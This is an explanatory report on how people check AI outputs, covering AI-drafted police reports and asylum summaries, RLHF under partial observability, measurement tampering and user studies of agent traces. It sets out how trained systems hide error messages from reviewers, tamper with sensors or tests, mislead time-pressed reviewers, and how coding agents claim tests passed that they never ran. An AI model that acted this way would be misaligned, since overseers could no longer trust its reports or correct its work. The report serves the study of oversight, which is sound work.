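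The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and that it will publish updated evaluations, but it plans no independent audit. The borders inspectorate has asked the campaigners for more information while choosing its topics for next year, but has not confirmed an inspection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January. WIRED named that model as the basis of the tools. If the Home Office moves to another model, it will need new checks, because the 2026 sample covers the old one.

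### Police reports drafted from body-camera sound

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes the narrative part of a police report. The officer selects a video file, and the software transcribes its audio. A language model then turns the transcript into a first-person account in the usual police-report style, as the civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) describes. The officer edits the draft, exports it and submits the final version.

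Axon says its AI drafts police reports strictly from the audio transcript. If a man silently put a knife on a table, the draft could mention it only if somebody had talked about it. Unrelated sounds can also end up in the report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes an AI-drafted report from Utah in which an officer turned into a frog. The software had picked up dialogue from a film playing in the background, though it is unclear whose product it was. Any officer would catch that mistake, but a line from a television crime drama could sound like something a suspect said.

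Axon's main safeguard is the officer, who must edit, review and approve every report and remains responsible for it. The officer was at the scene and can check the draft against memory as well as the recording. But a fluent account in the officer's own voice may influence that memory, especially if the officer reads it before recalling the event unaided. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges who read the report later have no such memory to check it against.

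Careful checking also takes time. Axon claims that the product halves the time officers spend writing reports, and short-staffed Michigan departments were considering it in October 2026 (Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026)). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after a three-month trial because it had not saved time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). One trial does not disprove Axon's claim, but it suggests that a department should measure the time the whole job takes, including corrections, before relying on the advertised saving.

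The digital-rights group EFF examined police records and Axon's manuals in 2025 and found that readers often could not tell which parts of a report AI had written. If a report contained a false statement, no record showed whether the officer or the software had introduced it. Some departments could not identify which reports contained AI text. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told Politico in 2024 that they had no way to search for these reports, and told EFF the same six months later. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any AI-assisted police narratives, though they hoped the technology would become reliable enough to use.

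Axon replies that Draft One follows existing practice, in which police save only the final, approved report (quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). Officers have long handled their own rough drafts this way, but when an officer writes every version, any error in the final report is the officer's. When software writes the first draft, deleting it removes the evidence of who wrote what. An officer questioned in court could then blame the software for a false statement with little risk of being contradicted.

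### California's law on first drafts

California's governor signed SB 524, a law on AI-assisted police reports, on 10 October 2025. When police use AI to write all or part of a report, they must disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, and maintain an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and the footage used to create the report (AGORA's summary of the law). The draft does not count as the officer's statement.

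Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require police to disclose when they use generative AI to write reports, but EFF had earlier named Utah among the states passing laws on AI-written reports.

Suppose a suspect says "I didn't push him" and the final report has him saying "I pushed him". How far an examiner can trace the error depends on which records survive:

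| Surviving records | What an examiner can establish |
|---|---|
| Final report only | What the report claims the suspect said |
| Final report and recording | That the report is wrong |
| Final report, recording and first draft | Whether the error was already in the AI draft |
| All of these and the transcript | Whether transcription or the later drafting introduced it |

The law covers the situation in the third row of the table. It does not list the transcript among the records police must keep, but an examiner could transcribe the recording again to see whether the same error appears.

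Keeping drafts would also let a department measure how carefully its officers review them. For example, it could plant known errors in training exercises and count how many remain in the signed versions. Counting edits alone would be less informative, because few edits could mean either an accurate draft or a careless officer. The required signature is also limited evidence of careful review, because it confirms that the officer reviewed the report but does not require the officer to replay the recording.

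### Measured errors in summaries and transcripts

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most models produced summaries that contained broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate. For three of the models, including GPT-4o, this happened in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were almost five times higher for AI summaries than for those written by people.

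A typical error of this kind drops the limit on a claim, turning "patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment helps patients". In an asylum interview, a claimant might say that the soldiers came in March, or perhaps April. If the summary gives only March and a document says April, the claimant appears to contradict the document, although the transcript shows they were unsure of the month.

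Newer models may do better than those in the 2025 study, but the study remains relevant to the asylum summaries because Open Rights Group identifies the model that produces them as GPT-4o. The study's percentages should not be applied directly to the summaries, since interviews differ from scientific papers and the Home Office has not published its instructions to the model. The medical consultations that Fox and colleagues studied are closer to an interview, but the error rates depended heavily on how strict the marking was. This is another reason for caution when comparing the pilot's 9% with later figures.

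Speech recognition can add errors before any summarising begins. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues compared recordings with transcripts made by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or gave false details about people. Whisper invented text more often when the recording contained long stretches without speech.

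The 1% rate comes from short segments, so it does not give the risk for a long encounter. If each segment carried an independent 1% risk, a 60-segment recording would have a 45% chance of containing at least one invention. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of Draft One's error rate, because real errors probably cluster in difficult recordings and the tests used 2023 versions of Whisper. Still, body-camera audio with silence, traffic and several people talking is hard for any transcription program, and the model drafts the report from the transcript alone.

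### Summaries with links and summaries without a source

A summary is much easier to check when each statement links to the passage behind it. The asylum summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript their information came from. The designers left these references out to keep the tool simple, and some users said they saved less time as a result. A caseworker who doubted a date would have had to search up to 50 pages for it, a check that might take half a minute with a link.

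Checking every statement would still be slow. If a summary made 40 statements and each check took 30 seconds, the caseworker would spend 20 of the 23 minutes the tool saved. A more practical rule would be to check every statement that counts towards a refusal.

Links from the summary to the transcript mainly help readers find substitutions, because an omitted fact has no statement in the summary to link from. Software could also highlight every transcript passage the summary doesn't use, so that a caseworker could read those passages. A passage that is cited but described too broadly would not be highlighted, so someone would still have to compare it with the summary to find the problem.

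All of these checks depend on keeping the source. If an office deleted the recording and transcript after approving a summary, a later reader could look for contradictions in the text or ask the people involved what they remembered, but neither would reliably expose a plausible sentence that nobody had said. Keeping the AI's first draft would show only that the sentence was in the summary from the start.

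## Training AI on the judgments of people who see only part of its behaviour

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched it on video. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*.

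*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2017) set out the training method later known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers have used versions of it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People compare two short clips of a system's behaviour, or two answers from a chatbot, and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip or answer a score. Training then adjusts the system to get higher scores.

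Training favours the errors that reviewers fail to notice. By contrast, a slide scanner that skips a fragment of tissue does so whether or not the fragment contains cancer. Suppose that a robot's first 1,000 attempts include ten real grasps and one that only looks real. Reviewers approve all 11, so 9% of their approvals are mistaken. With practice, the robot could repeat the fake 95% of the time but the real grasp only 60% of the time. The fake then gets the higher average score, so training steers the robot towards it until every approval is mistaken, even though the camera and the reviewers are no worse than they were at the start.

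### What training maximises

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a mathematical account of this problem. It uses four quantities:

- *s* is everything that happened during a task, step by step.
- *O*(*s*) is what the reviewer sees of it, such as a log.
- *G*(*s*) is the true value of what happened, by the reviewer's own standards.
- *B*(*s′* | *o*) is the probability the reviewer gives to *s′* having happened, after seeing *o*.

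A reviewer who sees only a log has to judge by the average value of the events that might lie behind it. This apparent value is

*A*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over every possible course of events *s′*. When comparing two logs, the reviewer picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*A*₁ − *A*₂))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. If β is 1 and the first log looks better by 2, the reviewer picks it 88% of the time.

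Given enough comparisons, a reward model can learn *A* from these choices, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Standard RLHF treats *A* as if it were *G*, and so trains the system to maximise average apparent value. This does no harm if the reviewer sees everything, because *A* and *G* are then equal. The same is true if the reviewer knows exactly how the system tends to behave and reasons perfectly, because the overestimates and underestimates then cancel out. Lang and colleagues call that second case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the system's behaviour, and a reviewer's beliefs about it may become outdated.

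The paper defines two ways training can go wrong, both relative to a reference behaviour, usually the best one available. In *deceptive inflation*, the reviewer overestimates the system's results by more on average than under the reference behaviour, which makes the system look better. In *overjustification*, the reviewer underestimates the results by less on average, but the results are actually worse because the system has put too much effort into making a good impression. The paper's example is a PhD student who uses the whole of a weekly meeting to describe last week's work, which keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

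Lang and colleagues proved that if training produces a system that looks best but isn't, it must have at least one of these faults compared with a system that is best but doesn't look it. On average, a system's apparent value equals its true value plus the reviewer's overestimation minus the reviewer's underestimation. So if a system has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than another, the reviewer must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less. The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how often they happen.

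The result assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that reviewers choose according to the formula above. It also assumes that the agent cannot directly control what the reviewer sees, for example by telling a client that their savings are growing when they are not. This last assumption is optimistic, because real agents write reports on their own work.

### A hidden error message

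In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The reviewer sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction, `2>/dev/null`, that discards error messages before they reach the log.

Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 when the error appears in the log and −5 when the agent discarded it, because the reviewer dislikes hidden errors.

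If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or CUDA may have failed without leaving a message. A reviewer who thinks these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure with a visible error gets −4, so the agent scores higher by hiding the error.

The table gives the average values for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the reviewer is 50% suspicious of such a log. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and the reviewer is 90% suspicious.

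| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% success) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When an installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent should log normally, but discarding errors looks better to the reviewer, so training produces deceptive inflation. When the chance is 10%, the agent should stop. But stopping looks suspicious, so training produces overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in both situations with a simulated reviewer, the agents behaved as the calculations predict.

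Telling reviewers to be more suspicious helps only sometimes. In the first situation, training favours normal logging once the reviewer's suspicion exceeds 83%. But if CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right behaviour, because attempting the installation always looks better to the reviewer than stopping.

A reviewer's trust can also cause problems. In a second example, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a numerical package. NumPy installs successfully half the time, and when it does, it leaves no message in the log. A reviewer who is 90% sure that silence means success trains the agent to skip the installation. One who is only 10% sure trains it to produce a long log that the reviewer doesn't want to read.

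### Correcting for what the reviewer could see

If developers knew exactly what reviewers saw and believed, they could try to infer true value from apparent value. Lang and colleagues worked out when this is possible. Some changes to the rewards average out to zero under the reviewer's beliefs, whatever the reviewer sees. These changes don't affect the feedback, so no amount of feedback can detect them. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true value, again apart from a constant.

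The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded errors, so a learning program can infer only the average value of those two outcomes from feedback. If the reviewer thinks them equally likely, the reviewer will make the same choices whether the true rewards are 10 for both outcomes, or 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded. A learning program that settled on the second pair would again teach the agent to hide errors. In the NumPy example, by contrast, the value of stopping can be inferred from other logs, and the value of a silent installation follows from that.

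In the paper's four test situations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version given the simulated reviewer's exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the answer. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors about the true value. Real reviewers are much harder to model, because their beliefs differ and nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events in a complex task.

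*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler step for cases where the reviewer's only problem is missing information. Developers would train the reward model on the same log the reviewer saw, instead of on the full record. This would prevent the reward model from learning to associate discarded errors with approval, as it might if it read the full record. But it would still score a log with no error message above one that shows a failure. Any gain would depend on whether the model could later apply what it had learned from logs to the full record, which the paper describes only as a theoretical possibility.

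*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with information the machine lacks. It shows that a reward model that uses only the current observation may fail to distinguish situations with different histories, while one that tracks what has probably happened can tell them apart. Such tracking might help a reward model follow a long task, but it would not reveal what a human reviewer had failed to see.

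Developers could also let reviewers see the full record in some cases, as Lang and colleagues mention, but these checks might need to be frequent. In the first CUDA situation, a hidden failure scores −5 when a reviewer checks the full record and −2 otherwise. If training responds to the average score, reviewers would have to check more than two-thirds of these cases for hiding a failure to score worse than admitting it. A heavier penalty for errors found this way would reduce the number of checks needed.

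### Book summaries judged from other summaries

Sometimes developers restrict the reviewer's view on purpose, because the material is too long to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the model could process only about 1,500 words at a time.

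Software cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually after four rounds. Reviewers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much to collect from someone who had read the entire book.

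After the first round, reviewers saw earlier summaries instead of the book and were told to judge each new summary only against those. A mistake in an early summary could therefore pass later reviews. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A reviewer with the same passage could reasonably have accepted that. In the next round, a reviewer following the instructions would have accepted a summary that mentioned the marriage proposal, because it appeared in the earlier summary.

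To test the finished system, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any single round, because errors accumulated. For example, if each round kept 90% of the important facts, only 66% would remain after four rounds.

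These results show the drawbacks of judging from machine-processed evidence, but they are not evidence that the model learned to exploit its reviewers. Training treated each summary as a separate task and passed no reward between rounds, so a misleading summary of a passage earned nothing extra for making a later summary look good.

Wu and colleagues wanted reviewers to consult the book when an input was confusing, but left this for later work, partly because their models could read little text at once. Current models can read a whole novel, but a human reviewer still needs hours to read one.

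### Reviewers with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five recruits, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could read the passage, but it averaged roughly 3,700 words, so finishing it in time would have required reading more than 1,200 words a minute. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

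The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the model's outputs before and after RLHF. The table shows how often reviewers accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted approval, learned from judgments on the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
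| Questions | Predicted approval, learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the AI was trained, reviewers' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more accurate. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests on them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

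After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test a reviewer wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two simple tests instead of human feedback, because they had noticed that reviewers relied on a few such tests.

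The findings are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they call their evidence "not comprehensive" because they did not repeat every experiment.

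When Wen and colleagues trained models to be correct instead of to win approval, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. They took this as a sign that their training code worked. But it does not address the criticism, because a bug in how the code predicted approval would not have affected these results.

Whatever the state of the code, reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs from these models after training, so the study is still good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the programming result is better read as a warning about rewarding a model for writing programs that pass a few simple tests.

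### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical, more capable system that plans its actions. An AI guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave a fake on the pedestal, or put a false picture in front of the camera. The videos look the same, and the plans may be too complicated for people to follow.

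More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. They don't want to rely on this, because a capable enough planner might fool all of the sensors, and because people would be in a permanent contest with their own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI instead. To predict that a doctored camera will show a diamond, the AI must in some sense represent the doctoring. Developers could add a *reporter*, a component that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations, and train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answers.

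Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and the other works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers match on every training example, because people can tell what happened in all of them. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, only the first reporter gives the right answer. If the people who prepare the training answers make mistakes, training will even favour the second reporter, which reproduces their mistakes.

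In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding why it was hard. Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024.

### Tests for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) turned the thought experiment into something researchers could test. In *measurement tampering*, a system interferes with several measurements so that they all indicate success when the real goal has not been met. For example, an AI that writes software might alter the tests so that its program passes.

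One of the four datasets simulates a vault in Python. Each example is a short program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the greatest hardness of any item in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so the hardness check still passes. The other two checks pass because the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

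The detector learns from simple programs in which the measurements are always right, and from complicated ones in which they may be wrong. Its training data doesn't label which of the complicated programs involve tampering. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

One of the better methods looks for cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tampered with only some of them. It trains a detector on a model's internal calculations in these cases, then applies it to cases where every measurement passes. Extra sensors are therefore useful even when a system can tamper with all of them, because the cases where it misses some provide training examples.

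On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple methods used for comparison, but the paper's text and summary table disagree on how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that might fake its profits, three methods helped but fell well short of such a detector. The task in the fourth dataset is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem developers would soon face, and the specialised methods did worse on it than the simple ones.

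The researchers created the tampering by hand or with GPT-4, so none of it came from a system that had learned to tamper during training. This may matter a great deal, because a detector tested by Wen and colleagues was almost perfect (0.993 on the same scale) at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on faulty programs from their own RLHF model. The reported bugs make it uncertain how typical that model was, but the result is still a reason to distrust a detector tested only on deliberately created examples.

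*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback after the reviewer has experienced the outcome. It argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever people are very uncertain, either because they can't see what has happened or because they can't predict what will happen, and that judgments about past outcomes are harder to influence. Someone who has tried to use CUDA knows whether it works, whatever the log showed. Waiting helps much less when the reviewer never experiences the harm, for instance if the agent also copied private files to another computer without leaving a trace in the log.

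## Users checking an agent's work from the steps it displays

Users often have to judge an AI agent's work before they can see how it turns out. For example, someone who asks an agent to compare ticket prices wants to know whether the answer is right before paying. Most interfaces therefore offer a *displayed trace*, the part of the agent's run that the user can see, often condensed.

### What the display contains

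Magentic-UI is an experimental interface for an agent that uses a web browser. It produced the shopping log that listed three items when the cart held two. Its display has five main parts:

| Part | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent proposes, which the user can edit | The agent |
| Action descriptions | Each action and the reason for it | The agent |
| Group summaries | A shorter account of the actions under each step of the plan | The agent |
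| Screenshots and live view | Pictures of the browser | Software that captures the screen |
| Final answer | The result and a summary of how the agent reached it | The agent |

The agent writes both the final answer and the action descriptions, so checking one against the other doesn't independently verify either. Screenshots are better evidence because they come directly from the browser, but they can be incomplete. The software sometimes takes one before the page has loaded. The agent can also read text further down a page without scrolling to it, and the screenshot then doesn't show what the agent relied on.

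Agents that write software usually finish with a report on what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log as the agent acts. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions.

That figure makes the reports look worse than they are, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A statement that the agent had updated twelve files would count as one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could score no more than 7%. Besides, few users would want a report that listed every file the agent opened.

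Claims with no support in the log are more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked individual claims by hand. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had searched the test files and never run them. Another report described a new pull request, a proposal to merge code, but the log contained no such action. The researchers drew no conclusion about how common these claims are, because their automated check disagreed too often with their own reading.

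They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log if the log contains every planned step in order. Even so, users have reason not to treat a report that fits the plan as confirmation that the agent followed the plan.

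### The aquarium tickets

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave each one and come back to it. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits.

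Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The agent also usually assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers did not count this assumption as an error unless the participant had specified otherwise, so a stricter count could have produced even worse results. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for example by using the average or only the weekend price. Nobody could have marked the answer right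 or wrong without knowing which method the user wanted.

Another task was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section. This kind of error is hard to spot in a list of actions, because the list shows what the agent did and the reader has to work out what is missing.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. A sensible estimate of a ticket price looks like a real price, so it gives users little reason to open the trace. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

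### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- The *flowchart* shows the main actions in order.
- The *citation* display justifies the answer in a short text, with links to the evidence.
- The *specification* lists the requirements a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent has met, and the assumptions the agent made.

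Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged answers that the agent had already produced. They could also open the full trace. The table shows how often they recognised a wrong answer and how long they spent on each task, including time thinking aloud.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
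| Specification | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display had its own three tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in only two of the three, so one unusually easy or hard task could account for much of the difference between displays. Participants using the specification also spent longer and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display). They may have caught the additional errors in the trace rather than in the specification.

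The researchers prepared all three displays by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong. The specification showed a tick for any requirement that the agent reported meeting in its trace. This was realistic, since an automatic version might make the same mistake, but a tick was not independent confirmation that the agent had met the requirement.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

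When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

A summary of the process mostly describes the approach, but many of the agent's errors were in carrying it out. For the aquarium question, a good approach is to find the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. A flowchart of these steps would reveal a mistake in the approach, such as forgetting one of the children, but it would look just as sensible if the agent had guessed one of the prices.

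A reasonable-looking process may be only weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent's wrong answers usually came from a strange approach. As agents get better at planning, errors of that kind should become rarer, and a sensible plan will be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

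Supporting evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display gave a source for every point they could think of. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

Hiding the process would not solve this, because participants also used it to find errors. One saw that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had children. Several felt lost when a display separated the evidence from the order in which the agent had found it.

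### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

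When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

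Confidence changed more. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's judgment | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the original interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A company could have used that doubt to decide when to ask for a second check. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the row of green ticks may have contributed.

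Twelve participants were enough for the first study to show that experienced users can overlook a made-up ticket price, and to reveal how this happens. Measuring how often it happens, or whether one display is better than another, takes many more people. If 13 of 24 independent judgments are correct, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The real uncertainty is greater because each participant made two of the judgments, and someone who was generally careful or careless may have been so in both. A new interface that raised detection by 20 percentage points could easily have shown no improvement in this study.

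The time saved is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a large reduction to a very small increase. The interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero. Both results are plausible, but they are too uncertain to predict what would happen in another group.

The setting probably made people more careful than usual. The researchers had asked them to look for errors, and many redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

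### A larger study with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing these checks did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

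Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. This supports the Microsoft finding that people can miss an error and still feel sure, although this study concerns code and a different interface.

Success varied from 8% on the hardest of the six tasks to 75% on the easiest. This range is much wider than the gap between the flowchart and the specification in the second Microsoft study, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from that gap.

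Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The first figure includes time spent repairing the code after finding the problem, so the difference alone does not show that users should spend longer. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the increase. Seeing the checks fail had at most a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that users become less alert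 again once the agent gets something right.

### A correct result from one fly

In the Microsoft studies, people trusted a good process and missed a wrong result. The opposite can also happen. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society research institute, July 2026) describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing whether AI agents could do ordinary research tasks.

In one test, the laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved in light and in darkness. It should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of data to represent all of them.

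That fly happened to move at close to the average speed of the group, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the result. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

The error matters because the same method could give a badly wrong answer for the next group of flies. The method also removes the variation between individuals, which a scientist needs to tell a real effect of the light from chance.

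The agent had in effect copied one fly's data for the others. A table of each fly's average speed would probably have revealed the error, because the rows would have been identical. A flowchart might not have revealed it if it had shown only the intended steps.

### Selected cues or the full record

The scientists found the fly error by going back through the agent's work, but Passi and Singh argue against interfaces that show everything, because people cannot take in so much. They cite an earlier study of Magentic-One, a system in which five agents work together. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read it.

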